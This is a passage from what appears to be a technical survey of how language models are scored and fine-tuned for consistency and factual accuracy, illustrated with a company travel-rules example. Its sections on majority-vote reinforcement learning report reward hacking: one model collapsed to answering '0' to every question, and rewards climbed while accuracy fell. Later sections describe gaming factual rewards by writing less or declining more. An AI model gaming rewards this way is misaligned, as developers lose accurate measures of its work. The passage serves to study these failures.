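The index is the chance that two wrong answers, picked at random, are the same. Suppose the company's model answers the travel question eight times and gets it right three times. If the five wrong answers are 60, 60, 60, 60 and 90, the index is (4×3 + 1×0)/(5×4) = 0.6. If they are 60, 60, 14, 45 and 90, it is (2×1)/(5×4) = 0.1. The model is right three times out of eight in both cases, but a majority vote returns 60 in the first case and the correct answer, 30, in the second.

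These are the average values for the two models with reasoning off and on:

| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 0.38 | 0.51 | 0.30 | 0.49 |
| AIME (competition mathematics) | 0.14 | 0.26 | 0.10 | 0.19 |
| AMC (competition mathematics) | 0.22 | 0.25 | 0.16 | 0.59 |
| GPQA-Diamond (four options) | 0.65 | 0.77 | 0.61 | 0.74 |
| MMLU-Pro (ten options) | 0.60 | 0.75 | 0.59 | 0.77 |

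The index rose in all ten comparisons. If reasoning had no effect, that would happen about one time in a thousand, although the comparisons aren't fully independent and several of the individual differences could be chance. A model also makes fewer mistakes when it reasons, so its index then comes from a smaller and probably harder set of problems. Althoubi checked for this by keeping only problems that the model got wrong at least twice in both modes. The index still rose in all nine comparisons that had enough problems left.

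Putting these values into the odds formula gives a rough estimate of how much evidence a match provides, which depends on the kind of question. On AIME, where an answer can be almost any number, a match multiplies the 32B model's odds of being right by about 10 without reasoning and about 5 with it. On GPQA-Diamond, a match multiplies the odds by only 1.6 without reasoning and 1.3 with it.

Reasoning also has an opposite effect, because it leaves fewer problems where the spread of wrong answers could decide the vote. The share of problems on which fewer than half of the answers were right fell from 36.9% to 13.6% on average. Across the eight models in the wider study, voting removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500 whether or not the models reasoned. Agreement also remained a good guide to correctness on that benchmark. For the 8B model, its AUROC was 0.92 with reasoning and 0.95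 without, and on the other benchmarks it was 0.81 and 0.87.

This experiment didn't involve fine-tuning, so it can't show whether fine-tuning makes wrong answers coincide. But if the link between agreement and correctness can change while the weights stay the same, it can presumably also change when fine-tuning alters them. A company that has learned to trust its starting model when seven of eight answers agree should test that rule again on the fine-tuned model.

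### Consistency and medical mistakes

In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) compared ten models and found that the more consistent ones more often reproduced mistakes from a fixed set that physicians had confirmed as real errors. They measured consistency by self-judgment rather than repeated sampling. Each model wrote something to a specification, such as an example of a medical concept, and then judged whether its own output met that specification.

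With accuracy on medical exam questions held constant, the more consistent models reproduced more of these mistakes (p = 0.036). Each 0.1 increase in consistency, on a scale where 0 is chance agreement and 1 is perfect agreement, went with about 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake. But within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept (p = 0.66).

The comparison covered only ten models from five companies, so some other difference in how the companies train their models could explain the link. The link also depended heavily on one of the twelve tests, in which a model gives a correct answer with an incomplete explanation and then judges that answer. A model that tends to approve whatever it is shown would look consistent on this test and might also overlook missing safety advice. Mancoridis and Hitzig acknowledge that they can't fully separate this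 tendency from consistency. Their result is a reason not to choose between models on consistency alone, but it doesn't show what will happen when a company makes one model more consistent.

### Training a model to agree with itself

Majority voting doesn't change the model, but the majority answer can also be used to train it. Test-time reinforcement learning (TTRL) does this with questions that have no answer key. The model writes many answers to each question, and TTRL uses the most common one as the label. Every answer that matches the label gets a reward of 1, and the rest get 0.

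The obvious danger, as Liao, Röhrich and colleagues (2026), in *Tool Verification for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning*, explain, is a feedback loop. A popular wrong answer earns the reward, training makes it more likely, and it wins the next vote by a larger margin. Suppose the company's model starts by favouring "60", and each round of training doubles the weight of the majority answer relative to the others:

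| Round | "60" (majority answer) | "30" (right answer) | "90" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 0.50 | 0.40 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.67 | 0.27 | 0.07 |
| 2 | 0.80 | 0.16 | 0.04 |
| 3 | 0.89 | 0.09 | 0.02 |

The first column of probabilities is also the average reward, so a developer would see the reward climb from 0.50 to 0.89 while accuracy fell from 40% to 9%. If "30" had started at 0.50, the same three rounds would have raised accuracy to 89%. The outcome depends on which answer is most common at the start, and on hard questions that answer is often wrong. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026), a survey of 58 studies of faulty reward checks, cites Liao and colleagues' finding that the majority answer was wrong on 26% of MATH-500 questions and 73% of AIME 2024 questions.

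A model can also collect the reward without answering the question. Zhang, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *Consistent Paths Lead to Truth*, warned that answering "0" to every mathematics problem would satisfy a majority-vote reward. Rahman, Shen and colleagues (2026), in *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?*, observed almost the same behaviour in Qwen2.5-3B, which they trained on science questions. The model improved at first, then collapsed after about 500 steps. At step 846, its written reasoning reached the right result for a question about preparing a sugar solution (68.4 grams of sugar) and another about the maximum speed of a wheel (a formula), but its final answer was 0 both times. All of its attempts ended in 0, which earned the full reward, so training had taught the model to discard solutions it could still work out.

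Reward and accuracy also diverged in other runs. When Rahman and colleagues trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct on mathematics, its performance fell as its reward rose. In one run that Gupta and Joshi describe, the share of rewards that were correct fell from about 0.80 to 0.48 within roughly 260 steps, while the reward kept rising. In another, the accuracy of the model's answers during training fell from 44.0% to 2.4%.

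Average accuracy can fail to show the damage. Gupta and Joshi also report that, pooled over three models, 21.6% of problems were lost and only 0.7% were newly learned, even though the models' accuracy on a single try stayed flat or rose. This resembles the change from model A to model B in the previous section.

### Why wrong majority labels can still give useful rewards

Training on agreement has also produced large gains. In the original TTRL study, Qwen2.5-Math-7B rose from 12.9% to 40.2% on AIME 2024, according to Gupta and Joshi. Liao and colleagues report that majority-vote training took Qwen3-4B from 50.4% to 88.4% on MATH-500 and from 0.0% to 36.4% on AIME 2024. Some of the improvement may come from better formatting or from finishing within the length limit, as in earlier examples. Qwen3-4B's starting score of exactly zero on AIME 2024 suggests that something other than mathematical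 ability was holding it back.

These gains are surprising because the labels can be very poor. At the start of the TTRL run, only 37% of the majority labels were correct, yet 92% of the rewards were. This can happen when most of the wrong answers differ from the wrong label. For example, a model might give 20 answers to a hard question. The most common answer, which is used as the label, appears three times and is wrong. The right answer appears once, and the other 16 answers are all different and wrong. The three answers that match the label are wrongly rewarded, and the right answer wrongly gets no reward. But the other 16 correctly get no reward, so 80% of the rewards are correct.

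That figure is less reassuring than it sounds, because every positive reward in the example went to a wrong answer. Training can still help because, as Wilson, Huang and Huang (2026) point out in *Wrong Votes, Right Gradients*, RL combines the updates from many questions into one change to shared weights. In their measurements, a question's own contribution accounted for less than 1% of the change in the model's output on that question. The effect of the errors therefore depends on whether those from different questions push the weights in the same direction.

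Suppose B questions each contribute an update v_i of typical length s, and ρ is the average alignment between them, from 0 for no shared direction to 1 for identical updates. The length of the combined update is

$$\left\|\sum_{i=1}^{B}v_i\right\|=s\sqrt{B\,\bigl(1+(B-1)\rho\bigr)}$$

With 256 questions, the sum of the updates has length 16s if ρ is 0 and 256s if ρ is 1. For Qwen3-4B-Base, the updates from true labels had an alignment of 0.022 on questions where the majority was right, enough to make their sum about 2.6 times as long as if they were unrelated. The errors from majority labels had an alignment of at most 0.0004, about the same as with a random reward, so they largely cancelled out.

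Wilson and colleagues tested this explanation by corrupting correct rewards in two ways and measuring the cosine between the resulting update and the true one. A cosine of 1 means the two updates point in the same direction, and 0 means they are unrelated. When they flipped 20% of the rewards at random, the cosine stayed at 1 within the margin of error. When they flipped 20% by a rule, penalising the longest right answers and rewarding the shortest wrong ones, it dropped to 0.29. With 31% flipped by this rule, it was −0.13, so the update pointed slightly away from the true one. Majority voting got 7.5% of the rewards wrong on the same answers, and its cosine was 0.997.

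The model also improved on problems it hadn't trained on, so it can't simply have been reinforcing its most common answers to them. Of 66 difficult test problems on which the starting model's majority answer was wrong, 13 had a correct majority after 20 training steps, about three times as many as resampling alone would produce.

Training on true labels still worked better than training on majority votes. On MATH-500, the accuracy of a majority vote over 64 answers was 74.7% before training, 77.2% after majority-vote training and 84.5% after training on true labels. The main analysis also stops at step 20, long before the collapse that Rahman and colleagues saw. Over the nine steps that Wilson and colleagues tracked in detail, errors were already adding up slightly faster than unrelated errors would.

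This is little help to the travel-claim company. If its model has learned many rules from the same old handbook, its mistakes may well be biased in the same direction. For example, it might give the older of two figures on every question. Larger batches wouldn't cancel out such errors.

### Rewarding agreement across paraphrases

Agreement can also serve as a reward when a model has documents to consult. In *Improving Consistency in Retrieval Augmented Systems With Group Similarity Rewards* (2025), the researchers reworded each question several times, retrieved Wikipedia passages for each wording, and rewarded answers that shared words with the answers to the other wordings. They tested Qwen-2.5-3B on TriviaQA using exact match, which requires the answer to be identical to the reference, and relaxed match, which only requires the answer to contain the reference.

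| Reward | Exact match | Relaxed match |
|---|---|---|
| None (starting model) | 42.0% | 58.0% |
| Agreement only | 51.5% | 59.0% |
| Accuracy only | 54.0% | 60.4% |
| Agreement and accuracy | 60.0% | 68.0% |

When agreement was the only reward, exact match rose by 9.5 points but relaxed match rose by only one. The model probably learned mainly to leave extra words out of its answers, since it named the right answer only slightly more often than before. Combining agreement with a reward based on an answer key raised relaxed match by ten points, so agreement seems to help when an answer key is also available.

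Even the run without an accuracy reward used outside information, because the model that wrote the paraphrases had seen the right answers. On another dataset, HotpotQA, paraphrases written without the answers had often drifted in meaning, and accuracy on those was 27.4%, compared with 37.0% on the original questions. The retrieved passages were a second source of information. On TriviaQA, different wordings of a question shared only about a third of their passages, so an answer that stayed the same across all the wordings usually had support from more than one text. The researchers caution that a consistently wrong system may seem more authoritative than an inconsistent one.

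### What separates the successes from the collapses

The starting model seems to matter most. In Rahman and colleagues' main comparison, only a model specialised in mathematics improved steadily with majority-vote rewards. They then trained the base version of Llama-3.2-3B on 52 billion more tokens of mathematical text and fine-tuned it on worked solutions with full reasoning. Majority-vote training succeeded after this preparation, but failed when the fine-tuning used the same problems without the reasoning. Varied answers alone were not enough. In their experiments with very little training data, Llama's answers were more diverse than Qwen's, but Llama generalised less well to new problems.

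The length of training matters too. Gupta and Joshi conclude that self-generated rewards can help on small sets of questions. But in the large-scale study they cite, every such reward eventually led to collapse, and even the most stable settings collapsed by about 1,000 steps. Good results from a short run are therefore weak evidence that a longer run will also end well.

Outside evidence about which answers are right can prevent much of the damage, even if it covers only part of the data or is often wrong. Liao and colleagues had a second model turn each solution into a short program, ran the program, and gave extra votes to answers that it confirmed. This raised Qwen3-4B's result on AIME 2024 from 36.4% to 40.0%. Gupta and Joshi report that only 25–39% of the answers that passed this check were correct, yet the extra votes helped in all 15 combinations of model and benchmark. Discarding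 the answers that failed the check made results worse. In another study they cite, obtaining true labels for 20% of the problems prevented collapse when the researchers targeted specific problems, but not when they chose them at random.

Somebody can check a sample of answers against the current handbook, even though the company can't run a program to check a travel deadline. Gupta and Joshi recommend reporting how often the rewards are correct, as well as how often the majority labels are. Repeating the handbook check during training would reveal whether the model was earning more and more reward for answering "60 days".

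## How factual accuracy is scored

A simple way to score factual accuracy is to choose a set of questions and a source to treat as correct, such as the current handbook, and count the answers that agree with it. With short answers, the main difficulty is deciding how to score questions the model declines to answer. Longer answers usually mix true and false statements, so the scorer has to break them into separate claims first.

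### Correct, incorrect or not attempted

SimpleQA, the set of short factual questions mentioned earlier, comes with instructions for a grader, usually another language model that can see the reference answer. The grader marks each answer as correct, incorrect or not attempted. If C, I and A are the numbers of answers with each mark, a tester can report at least four figures:

$$\text{accuracy}=\frac{C}{C+I+A}\qquad\text{abstention rate}=\frac{A}{C+I+A}$$

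$$\text{accuracy on attempted questions}=\frac{C}{C+I}\qquad\text{guess rate}=\frac{I}{I+A}$$

The guess rate is the share of wrong answers among the questions the model either got wrong or declined to answer. Lucky guesses don't count towards it, because the grader can't tell them from answers the model knew.

These figures can move in different directions after fine-tuning. Amatya, Setty and colleagues (2026), in *Do Factuality Methods Make LLMs More Factual?*, fine-tuned Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct with several published methods for improving factual accuracy and gave each version the same 1,000 SimpleQA questions. The table shows the starting model and two of the fine-tuned versions, FLAME and FAITH:

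| Model | Correct | Incorrect | Not attempted | Accuracy | Accuracy on attempted | Guess rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 34 | 154 | 812 | 0.034 | 0.181 | 0.16 |
| FLAME | 32 | 117 | 851 | 0.032 | 0.215 | 0.12 |
| FAITH | 49 | 951 | 0 | 0.049 | 0.049 | 1.00 |

FLAME raised accuracy on attempted questions from 0.181 to 0.215, although the model answered two fewer questions correctly. Accuracy rose because the model declined 39 more questions, nearly all in place of wrong answers.

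That may still be worth having. If the model had declined 39 of its attempted questions at random, it would have lost about seven right answers instead of two, and its accuracy on attempted questions wouldn't have changed. So it seems to have declined mostly questions it would have got wrong. However, each model attempted fewer than 200 questions, and a difference of 3.4 points on so few could easily be due to chance.

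FAITH has the highest accuracy of the three because it answered every question, but 951 of its answers were wrong. FLAME has the highest accuracy on attempted questions, but a model that answered a single easy question correctly and declined the other 999 would score even higher. The harmonic mean of the two accuracies, a common compromise, is 0.057 for the starting model and 0.056 for FLAME, so it does not reflect the change in behaviour. The three raw counts are more informative than any of these ratios.

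### Why right-or-wrong grading rewards guessing

Many tests give one point for a right answer and zero for anything else, so declining to answer scores the same as a wrong answer. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares this to an exam with no penalty for wrong answers, where a student should never leave a question blank. A model with probability p of being right scores p points on average by guessing and zero by declining. Even a random guess at somebody's birthday scores about 1/365 of a point on average, which is more than the zero for "I don't know".

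"Why Language Models Hallucinate" examined ten widely used benchmarks and found that nine gave no credit for "I don't know". The tenth, WildBench, could give partial credit, but its scoring guide might still rank an admission of ignorance below a fair answer containing false statements. Such scoring encourages models to guess. In May 2025, DeepSeek-V3 was asked three times for the birthday of Adam Kalai, who co-wrote the paper, and told to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates, all wrong.

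The remedy is to charge for wrong answers. Suppose a right answer earns 1 point, declining earns 0, and a wrong answer costs k points. The expected score from answering is

$$p\cdot 1-(1-p)\,k$$

which is above zero only if p is greater than k/(1+k). To make the break-even confidence equal to some chosen value t, set t = k/(1+k) and solve for k:

$$k=\frac{t}{1-t}$$

A threshold of 0.5 therefore needs a penalty of 1, a threshold of 0.75 a penalty of 3, and a threshold of 0.9 a penalty of 9. (Kalai and colleagues print a penalty of 2 for 0.75, but their formula gives 3.) With a penalty of 3, a model that is 60% confident loses 0.6 points on average by answering, and one that is 90% confident gains 0.6. Ordinary right-or-wrong grading uses a t of 0.

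Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the threshold, for example by telling the model to answer only if it is more than 75% confident. Otherwise, whether a cautious model outscores a bolder one depends on the penalty for errors, and the scores can't distinguish inaccurate confidence from a different assumption about that penalty. They would add these thresholds to established benchmarks, because a separate hallucination test has little influence while the main rankings still reward guessing.

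The argument about incentives proves that a test-taker who wants the highest score should guess, but it doesn't measure how much of the guessing in current models comes from this incentive. Kalai and colleagues also concede that the ideal penalty depends on the harm an error does in a particular use, which makes it impractical to set for a general benchmark. The travel-claim company doesn't have this problem. If an employee who gets no answer has to make a short phone call, while one who gets a wrong answer may lose several hundred euros, a threshold of 0.9 seems reasonable. The company can use it to score both its starting model and its fine-tuned model.

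### How much current models guess

*AA-Omniscience v1.1*, a benchmark from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, does penalize errors. It tests recall of facts in fields such as law, health and software engineering. Its net score is the percentage of right answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is equivalent to a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer. It also reports the guess rate, which it calls the "hallucination rate", and counts partly correct answers as non-guesses.

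The next table combines Artificial Analysis' current entry for Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 with October figures from its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026). The figures marked "about" follow from the published ones, and the last column shows what the scores would be with a penalty of 9.

| Model | Right | Wrong | Guess rate | Net score | Score with a penalty of 9 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 79% | about 12% | about 57% | 67 | about −30 |
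| Gemini 4 Carbon | 58% | about 5% | 11% | 54 | about 15 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | about 65% | about 17% | 50% | 48 | about −90 |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 48% | about 2% | 4% | 46 | about 30 |

Fable 5.2 answers far more questions correctly than Google's Gemini 4 Argon, but when it doesn't get a question right, it usually gives a wrong answer, whereas Argon almost always declines to answer. Fable comes first with no penalty for wrong answers or a penalty of 1. With a penalty of 9, Argon comes first and Fable third. The models might well decline more often if they were told about the higher penalty, so the last column doesn't predict how they would behave then.

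The guess rate can also be misleading on its own. Fable's rate is slightly higher than Claude Opus 5.5's, but Fable gives fewer wrong answers overall because it has fewer gaps in its knowledge. A model also doesn't need to know much to get a low rate, since one that declined every question would score 0%. The small LFM3-1.7B, for example, has the third-lowest rate on the leaderboard, at 8%.

Settings affect factual accuracy scores as much as they affect consistency scores. With the same weights, Gemini 4 Carbon has a guess rate of 11% at high reasoning effort and 4% at medium effort, so a comparison of a model before and after fine-tuning has to keep the effort level fixed.

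Models have improved a great deal on this test. In results published in November 2025, even the best models had net scores only slightly above zero (Artificial Analysis, 2025). Artificial Analysis has since removed questions that had become too easy, which lowered most models' scores, but Fable still scores 67.

The incentives have also begun to change. Artificial Analysis' *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology* gives accuracy on this test a 10% weight in the firm's overall index and not guessing a separate 5%. With these weights, a model that gets 60% of the questions right and answers a tenth of the rest incorrectly gains, on average, from answering another question only if its answer has more than about a 59% chance of being right.

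### Scoring a long answer claim by claim

A biography or an explanation of the travel rules may contain twenty statements of which three are false, so each claim is usually scored separately. A language model first splits the answer into claims that can be checked on their own. From "You have 60 days to file and must attach receipts", it should extract one claim about the deadline and another about the receipts. The software then retrieves evidence for each claim from a fixed collection or a web search. Finally, a second model reads the evidence and labels the claim as supported or not.

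If an answer contains T claims and the evidence supports S of them, the standard formulas are

$$P=\frac{S}{T}\qquad R_K=\min\left(1,\frac{S}{K}\right)\qquad F_1@K=\frac{2\,P\,R_K}{P+R_K}$$

P is factual precision, and R_K is recall at K, which counts an answer as complete once it contains K supported claims. F1@K is the harmonic mean of the two, so it is high only if both are high.

Suppose the company asks two models to explain the travel rules. One gives a short answer with six claims, and the handbook supports all of them. The other gives a long answer with 30 claims, of which the handbook supports 24.

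| Measure | Short answer | Long answer |
|---|---|---|
| Supported claims | 6 of 6 | 24 of 30 |
| Precision | 1.00 | 0.80 |
| Recall at K = 20 | 0.30 | 1.00 |
| F1@20 | 0.46 | 0.89 |
| F1@6 | 1.00 | 0.89 |

The short answer scores higher on precision, and the long one scores higher on F1@20. If K is 6 instead of 20, the short answer scores higher on F1 too. An employee might prefer either, because the long answer covers more of the rules, but the 60-day deadline could be one of its six unsupported claims.

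The Mistral biographies described earlier are a real example of this trade-off. Fine-tuning on the model's own filtered writing made them much more precise but also much shorter. Multiplying average precision by average length gives roughly 19 supported claims per biography before fine-tuning and 8 after.

Recall at K counts supported claims without considering which facts they state, so an answer can reach 20 without mentioning the deadline at all. Li, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Knowledge-Level Consistency Reinforcement Learning*, define the ideal differently, as the share of all correct and relevant facts that the answer includes. Nobody has the full list for an open-ended question, so they approximate it. They sample eight answers from the starting model, keep the claims that Wikipedia supports, and remove duplicates and unimportant items. They then compare each item on this checklist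 with a new answer and label it consistent, contradictory or missing:

$$R_{\text{checklist}}=\frac{N_{\text{consistent}}}{N_{\text{consistent}}+N_{\text{contradictory}}+N_{\text{missing}}}$$

A checklist made from the starting model's own answers can't include facts that the model never states. The company could do better by writing its own list of perhaps ten rules that a good answer must contain. An answer that gives the old deadline would then contradict a specific item, instead of lowering precision by a thirtieth.

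The way precision is averaged can also change the result. Most reports calculate precision for each answer and then average, which gives an answer with two claims as much weight as one with fifty. In Amatya and colleagues' test, the starting model's biographies contained an average of 27.6 claims, of which 12.0 were supported. Pooling all the claims would give a precision of about 43%, but the average over biographies was 35%.

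The other convention covers answers that contain no claims, for which S/T is undefined. Amatya and colleagues give these answers a precision of zero. Under this rule, FAITH, whose training had reduced most of its answers to a word or a short phrase, scored 0.101 on a set of general factual instructions. Excluding the answers without claims would have raised its precision to 0.781.

### From FActScore to VeriScore

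Three scoring systems account for much of the published work on long answers, and each later one was designed to fix a problem with the earlier ones. According to Amatya and colleagues, FActScore (Min and colleagues, 2023) established the method of splitting an answer into atomic facts, which are statements that each contain a single piece of information. FActScore applied this method to biographies, and its way of extracting facts doesn't carry over to other subjects.

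SAFE (Wei and colleagues, 2024) extended the approach to other subjects by adding two steps after extraction. One rewrites vague references, so that "she moved there in 1990" names the person and place and can be looked up with a search engine. The other checks whether each claim is relevant to the question.

Song and colleagues, who introduced VeriScore in 2024, objected that SAFE's relevance check also threw out many checkable claims. VeriScore omits that check and extracts only claims that evidence could verify, leaving out opinions and advice, for example. It also reads the neighbouring sentences during extraction, so it can fill in names and places without a separate rewriting step.

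Each change alters which claims are counted. "Paris is lovely in spring and has two main airports" might count as two atomic facts in one system and one verifiable claim in another. A precision of 60% from FActScore is therefore not comparable to 60% from VeriScore, and a published score for the starting model is a useful baseline only if it comes from the same system with the same settings.

### How the score changes when the answers don't

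Even with one scoring system, the scores depend heavily on choices that readers rarely see. Amatya and colleagues examined several of these choices by scoring the same answers in different ways. They used VeriScore to score answers from a starting model and five fine-tuned versions of it, in response to 495 requests for biographies and 253 general factual instructions.

They first added back the relevance check that VeriScore had dropped. Asked for a biography of the garden designer Diego Suarez, one model wrote that it had no information about him, then explained that garden designers consider the climate and the soil type. VeriScore correctly counted these claims as supported, although they are not about Suarez. For each model that wrote at length, about two-fifths of the biographies contained at least one such irrelevant claim. Crediting only relevant claims lowered these models' precision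 by 4 to 7 points on biographies and by 11 to 15 points on the general instructions.

VeriScore also wrongly counted "was a community leader" and "was an community leader" as two supported facts about the same woman, and it treated bare song titles as claims.

Changing the evidence source made a larger difference. VeriScore normally checks each claim against ten web search results. When the researchers checked the biographies against the subject's Wikipedia article instead, precision fell by about 20 points for the models that wrote at length, from 35% to 14% for the starting model. FLAME's precision went from slightly below the starting model's to slightly above it. Wikipedia supported only two-fifths of the claims that web search had supported, and few that web search had not.

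The other three-fifths, labeled "not supported", may include true claims as well as false ones. An article may omit a true detail, and the software, which searched the article by keywords in 25-word passages, may have missed sentences that were there. For comparison, with web search as the source, no fine-tuned model's precision on the biographies differed from the starting model's by more than seven points.

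As in the invented example, the choice of K matters. Researchers often set K to the median number of claims in the answers they are comparing, so adding another model to the comparison can change every model's score. For one fixed set of biographies by the starting model, F1@K was 0.44 with K = 5 and 0.33 with K = 29. One fine-tuned model's small advantage over the starting model was statistically significant at K = 20 but not at K = 23. A developer should therefore fix K before scoring anything and use the same K for both models.

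Short answers avoid K and the extraction step, but they still need a judge. Amatya and colleagues graded answers to TruthfulQA, the set of questions that invite common misconceptions, first with GPT-4o and then with gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI. Switching judges changed up to a third of the labels and raised the starting model's measured accuracy from 41.6% to 46.6% without any training. Two fine-tuned models scored much lower than the starting model with both judges. But the most accurate model under GPT-4o came second under gpt-oss-120b, so small differences between models may depend on the judge.

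Finally, the same scorer can give different results on the same text. When the researchers ran the claim extraction twice, fewer than half of the answers produced identical lists of claims. Many of the differences are probably harmless changes in wording. But when they evaluated one model twice with SAFE on 64 prompts, F1@100 differed by 1.5 points, with a confidence interval from −2.1 to +5.0. So a gain of one or two points on a test of that size is not evidence of improvement. Scoring both models in the same session, on the same prompts, removes some of this noise, but not the variation in extraction.

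### What people found when they checked the labels

The automatic labels can be wrong in either direction, so Amatya and colleagues' results need a human check.

 

Two of the paper's authors did that check by independently labelling the same 300 claims, 50 from each model, without seeing the automatic labels. They read each claim, its context and the retrieved evidence, and judged whether the evidence supported the claim. Both thought that 24 of the 300 weren't claims.

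The two people agreed on 78% of the claims they could compare. Where they agreed, VeriScore matched them 84% of the time. It was right on 97% of the claims it had accepted but only 65% of those it had rejected, so it probably underestimates precision. Applying these rates to the starting model's 35% precision on biographies would give about 57%. This estimate is rough because the sample deliberately balanced accepted and rejected claims, mixed two kinds of prompt, and left out the claims on which the two people disagreed.

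The relevance filter had the same weakness. It was right on 99% of the claims it kept but only 55% of those it removed, so the drops of 4 to 15 points are upper limits.

These errors distort a before-and-after comparison less if they affect both models equally. But fine-tuning can change how a model writes, and if the new model uses longer sentences or more obscure details, the verifier may reject more of its true claims. The company can test for this by having someone check perhaps 50 accepted and 50 rejected claims from each model.

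### Agreement with a chosen source on chosen questions

The people in this check used only the retrieved evidence, not their own knowledge, so even they weren't judging whether a claim was true. If the company uses its document folder as the evidence collection, a perfect verifier will find the old handbook and label "60 days" as supported. Removing outdated editions from the collection would improve the score's accuracy more than a better verifier would.

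The choice of questions matters as much as the source. Amatya and colleagues used a version of LongFact, a set of prompts for long factual answers, that was regenerated in 2026. Scores for identical weights differed by about 19 points between this version and the 2024 one. New questions don't always change scores this much. Across 86 models, Artificial Analysis found that net scores on its public and private questions had a correlation of 0.991 and differed by 0.2 points on average. That is good evidence that a score carries over to more questions of the same kind, but it doesn't show that the score carries over to different ones, such as questions about a company's travel rules.

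The right answer to some questions also depends on who is asking. Kalai and colleagues give the example of a user who asks about phones but means landlines. If the company's main handbook sets a 30-day limit but its Madrid office has a 45-day limit, "30 days" is wrong for an employee in Madrid. A test set can catch this error only if its questions name the office and its answer key contains the local rule.

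## What happens when the factual score becomes the training reward

A company can use a program that scores factual accuracy to train the model as well as to test it. The model can then raise this factual reward by making fewer false claims, but also by writing less, declining more questions, or adding safe statements that nobody asked for.

### Turning scores into ranked pairs

Tian and colleagues published an early method of this kind, FactTune, in 2023. For each of 296 well-known people, they sampled ten short biographies from Llama-1-7B at a temperature of 1. FActScore then measured the share of each biography's claims that Wikipedia supported. In every pair of biographies of the same person, the one with the higher share became the preferred answer. Ten biographies make 45 pairs, so the 296 people yielded up to 13,320 pairs for DPO. (A variant without Wikipedia scored each claim by how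 often a model gave the same answer when asked about it 20 times.)

Llama-2-7B's biographies of 59 other people contained an average of 12.2 correct and 5.2 incorrect claims before DPO, and 17.1 and 2.0 afterwards, so the gain didn't come from writing less. Since FActScore had also been used to produce the training pairs, the researchers had people check biographies by the Llama-1 version. Accuracy rose from 58.2% to 84.6% according to these raters and from 66.9% to 92.1% according to FActScore. FActScore's figures were higher both times, but the two gains were almost the same size. The raters also used Wikipedia, so their check tested FActScore's scoring but not Wikipedia's accuracy.

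The effect of preference training depends heavily on where the preferred answers come from. *FLAME* (Lin, Gao and colleagues, 2024) compared biographies that Llama-2-7B wrote with and without retrieved documents. FActScore was 55.4% with the documents and 39.1% without them. DPO with the document-assisted biographies as the preferred answers lowered the model's score without documents to 23.5% and raised its errors from 22 to 35 per biography. When both answers in each pair came from the unassisted model and the one with the higher FActScore was preferred, the score rose to 41.6%. These results fit the earlier finding that training on verified but unfamiliar text can make a model less accurate.

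FLAME, the method they built on this result, first sorts instructions by whether they call for facts. For those that do, it adds pairs ranked by factual score to the usual pairs ranked by how well the answer follows the instruction. With a 70-billion-parameter model, the published biography score was 47.9%, compared with 42.3% for the standard pipeline, and a judge preferred FLAME's answers 51.2% of the time. The pairs didn't produce the gain in biography score, because the model had already reached 49.5% after FLAME's SFT stage, according to the published figures that Amatya and colleagues list. DPO training on the pairs then lowered the score slightly. DPO also lowered the standard pipeline's score, from 44.7% to 42.3%.

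### When preference data favour false answers

Ordinary preference data can do more harm than that, because judges may prefer a fluent false answer to a hesitant true one. Chaduvula, Radwan and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing Hallucinations in LLMs via Factuality-Aware Preference Learning*, fine-tuned seven models on 45,000 pairs, using both ordinary DPO and their own version, F-DPO. GPT-4o-mini rated answers to held-back prompts from 0 to 10 for factual accuracy. The table shows the share of answers rated below 5:

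| Model | Starting model | Ordinary DPO | F-DPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-14B | 7.2% | 8.0% | 0.8% |
| Qwen3-8B | 42.4% | 30.2% | 8.4% |
| Qwen2-7B | 18.2% | 23.8% | 8.2% |
| Llama-3-8B | 25.8% | 29.0% | 15.4% |
| Llama-3.2-1B | 43.2% | 40.0% | 30.0% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 7.2% | 9.2% | 6.8% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 9.8% | 14.2% | 11.6% |

Ordinary DPO made five of the seven models worse. The size of the effect may differ on other preference data, because the researchers added invented false answers and rebalanced the mixture, which may have made pairs with a false preferred answer unusually common.

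F-DPO makes two changes. If the preferred answer is false and the rejected one is true, it swaps the labels. If exactly one answer is true, it also subtracts a constant λ, set to 100, from the DPO margin m. The strength of a pair's pull on the weights is proportional to

$$\frac{1}{1+e^{\beta(m-\lambda)}}$$

For example, with β = 0.1 and no subtraction, the pull weakens from 0.5 at the start to 0.12 when m reaches 20. With λ = 100, the pull is still above 0.99 at m = 20, so training keeps pushing the true and false answers apart.

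The results for F-DPO look very good, except for Gemma-2-2B, which remained worse than its starting model. But GPT-4o-mini both judged the results and labelled the training answers as true or false, so a model could have learned to avoid only the mistakes that GPT-4o-mini detects. Two checks reduce this concern. GPT-4o-mini's ratings had a correlation of 0.8 with human ratings on a sample of answers. Qwen2.5-14B also improved on multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, which have a fixed answer key. It scored 50.0% before training, 47.2% after ordinary DPO and 58.5% after F-DPO.

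### Reinforcement learning and the penalty for drift

FactTune scores a fixed set of answers before training begins. RL scores new answers throughout training, so if the model happens on a new way to raise the score, training can reinforce it. To limit this, developers usually maximise the average of the reward minus the drift penalty mentioned earlier:

$$r(x,y)-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_0(y\mid x)}$$

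Here x is the question, y the answer, π the model in training and π₀ the starting model. If training has made an answer 20 times as likely, the logarithm is 3.0. With β = 0.1, that answer needs 0.3 more reward to justify the change. With β = 0.001, it needs only 0.003 more, so the model can change a lot for a tiny gain in reward.

Chen, Kulikov and colleagues (2026), in *Learning to Reason for Factuality*, combined precision, detail and relevance in one reward:

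$$r=\frac{S}{T+1}+\lambda\log(1+S)+\mu w$$

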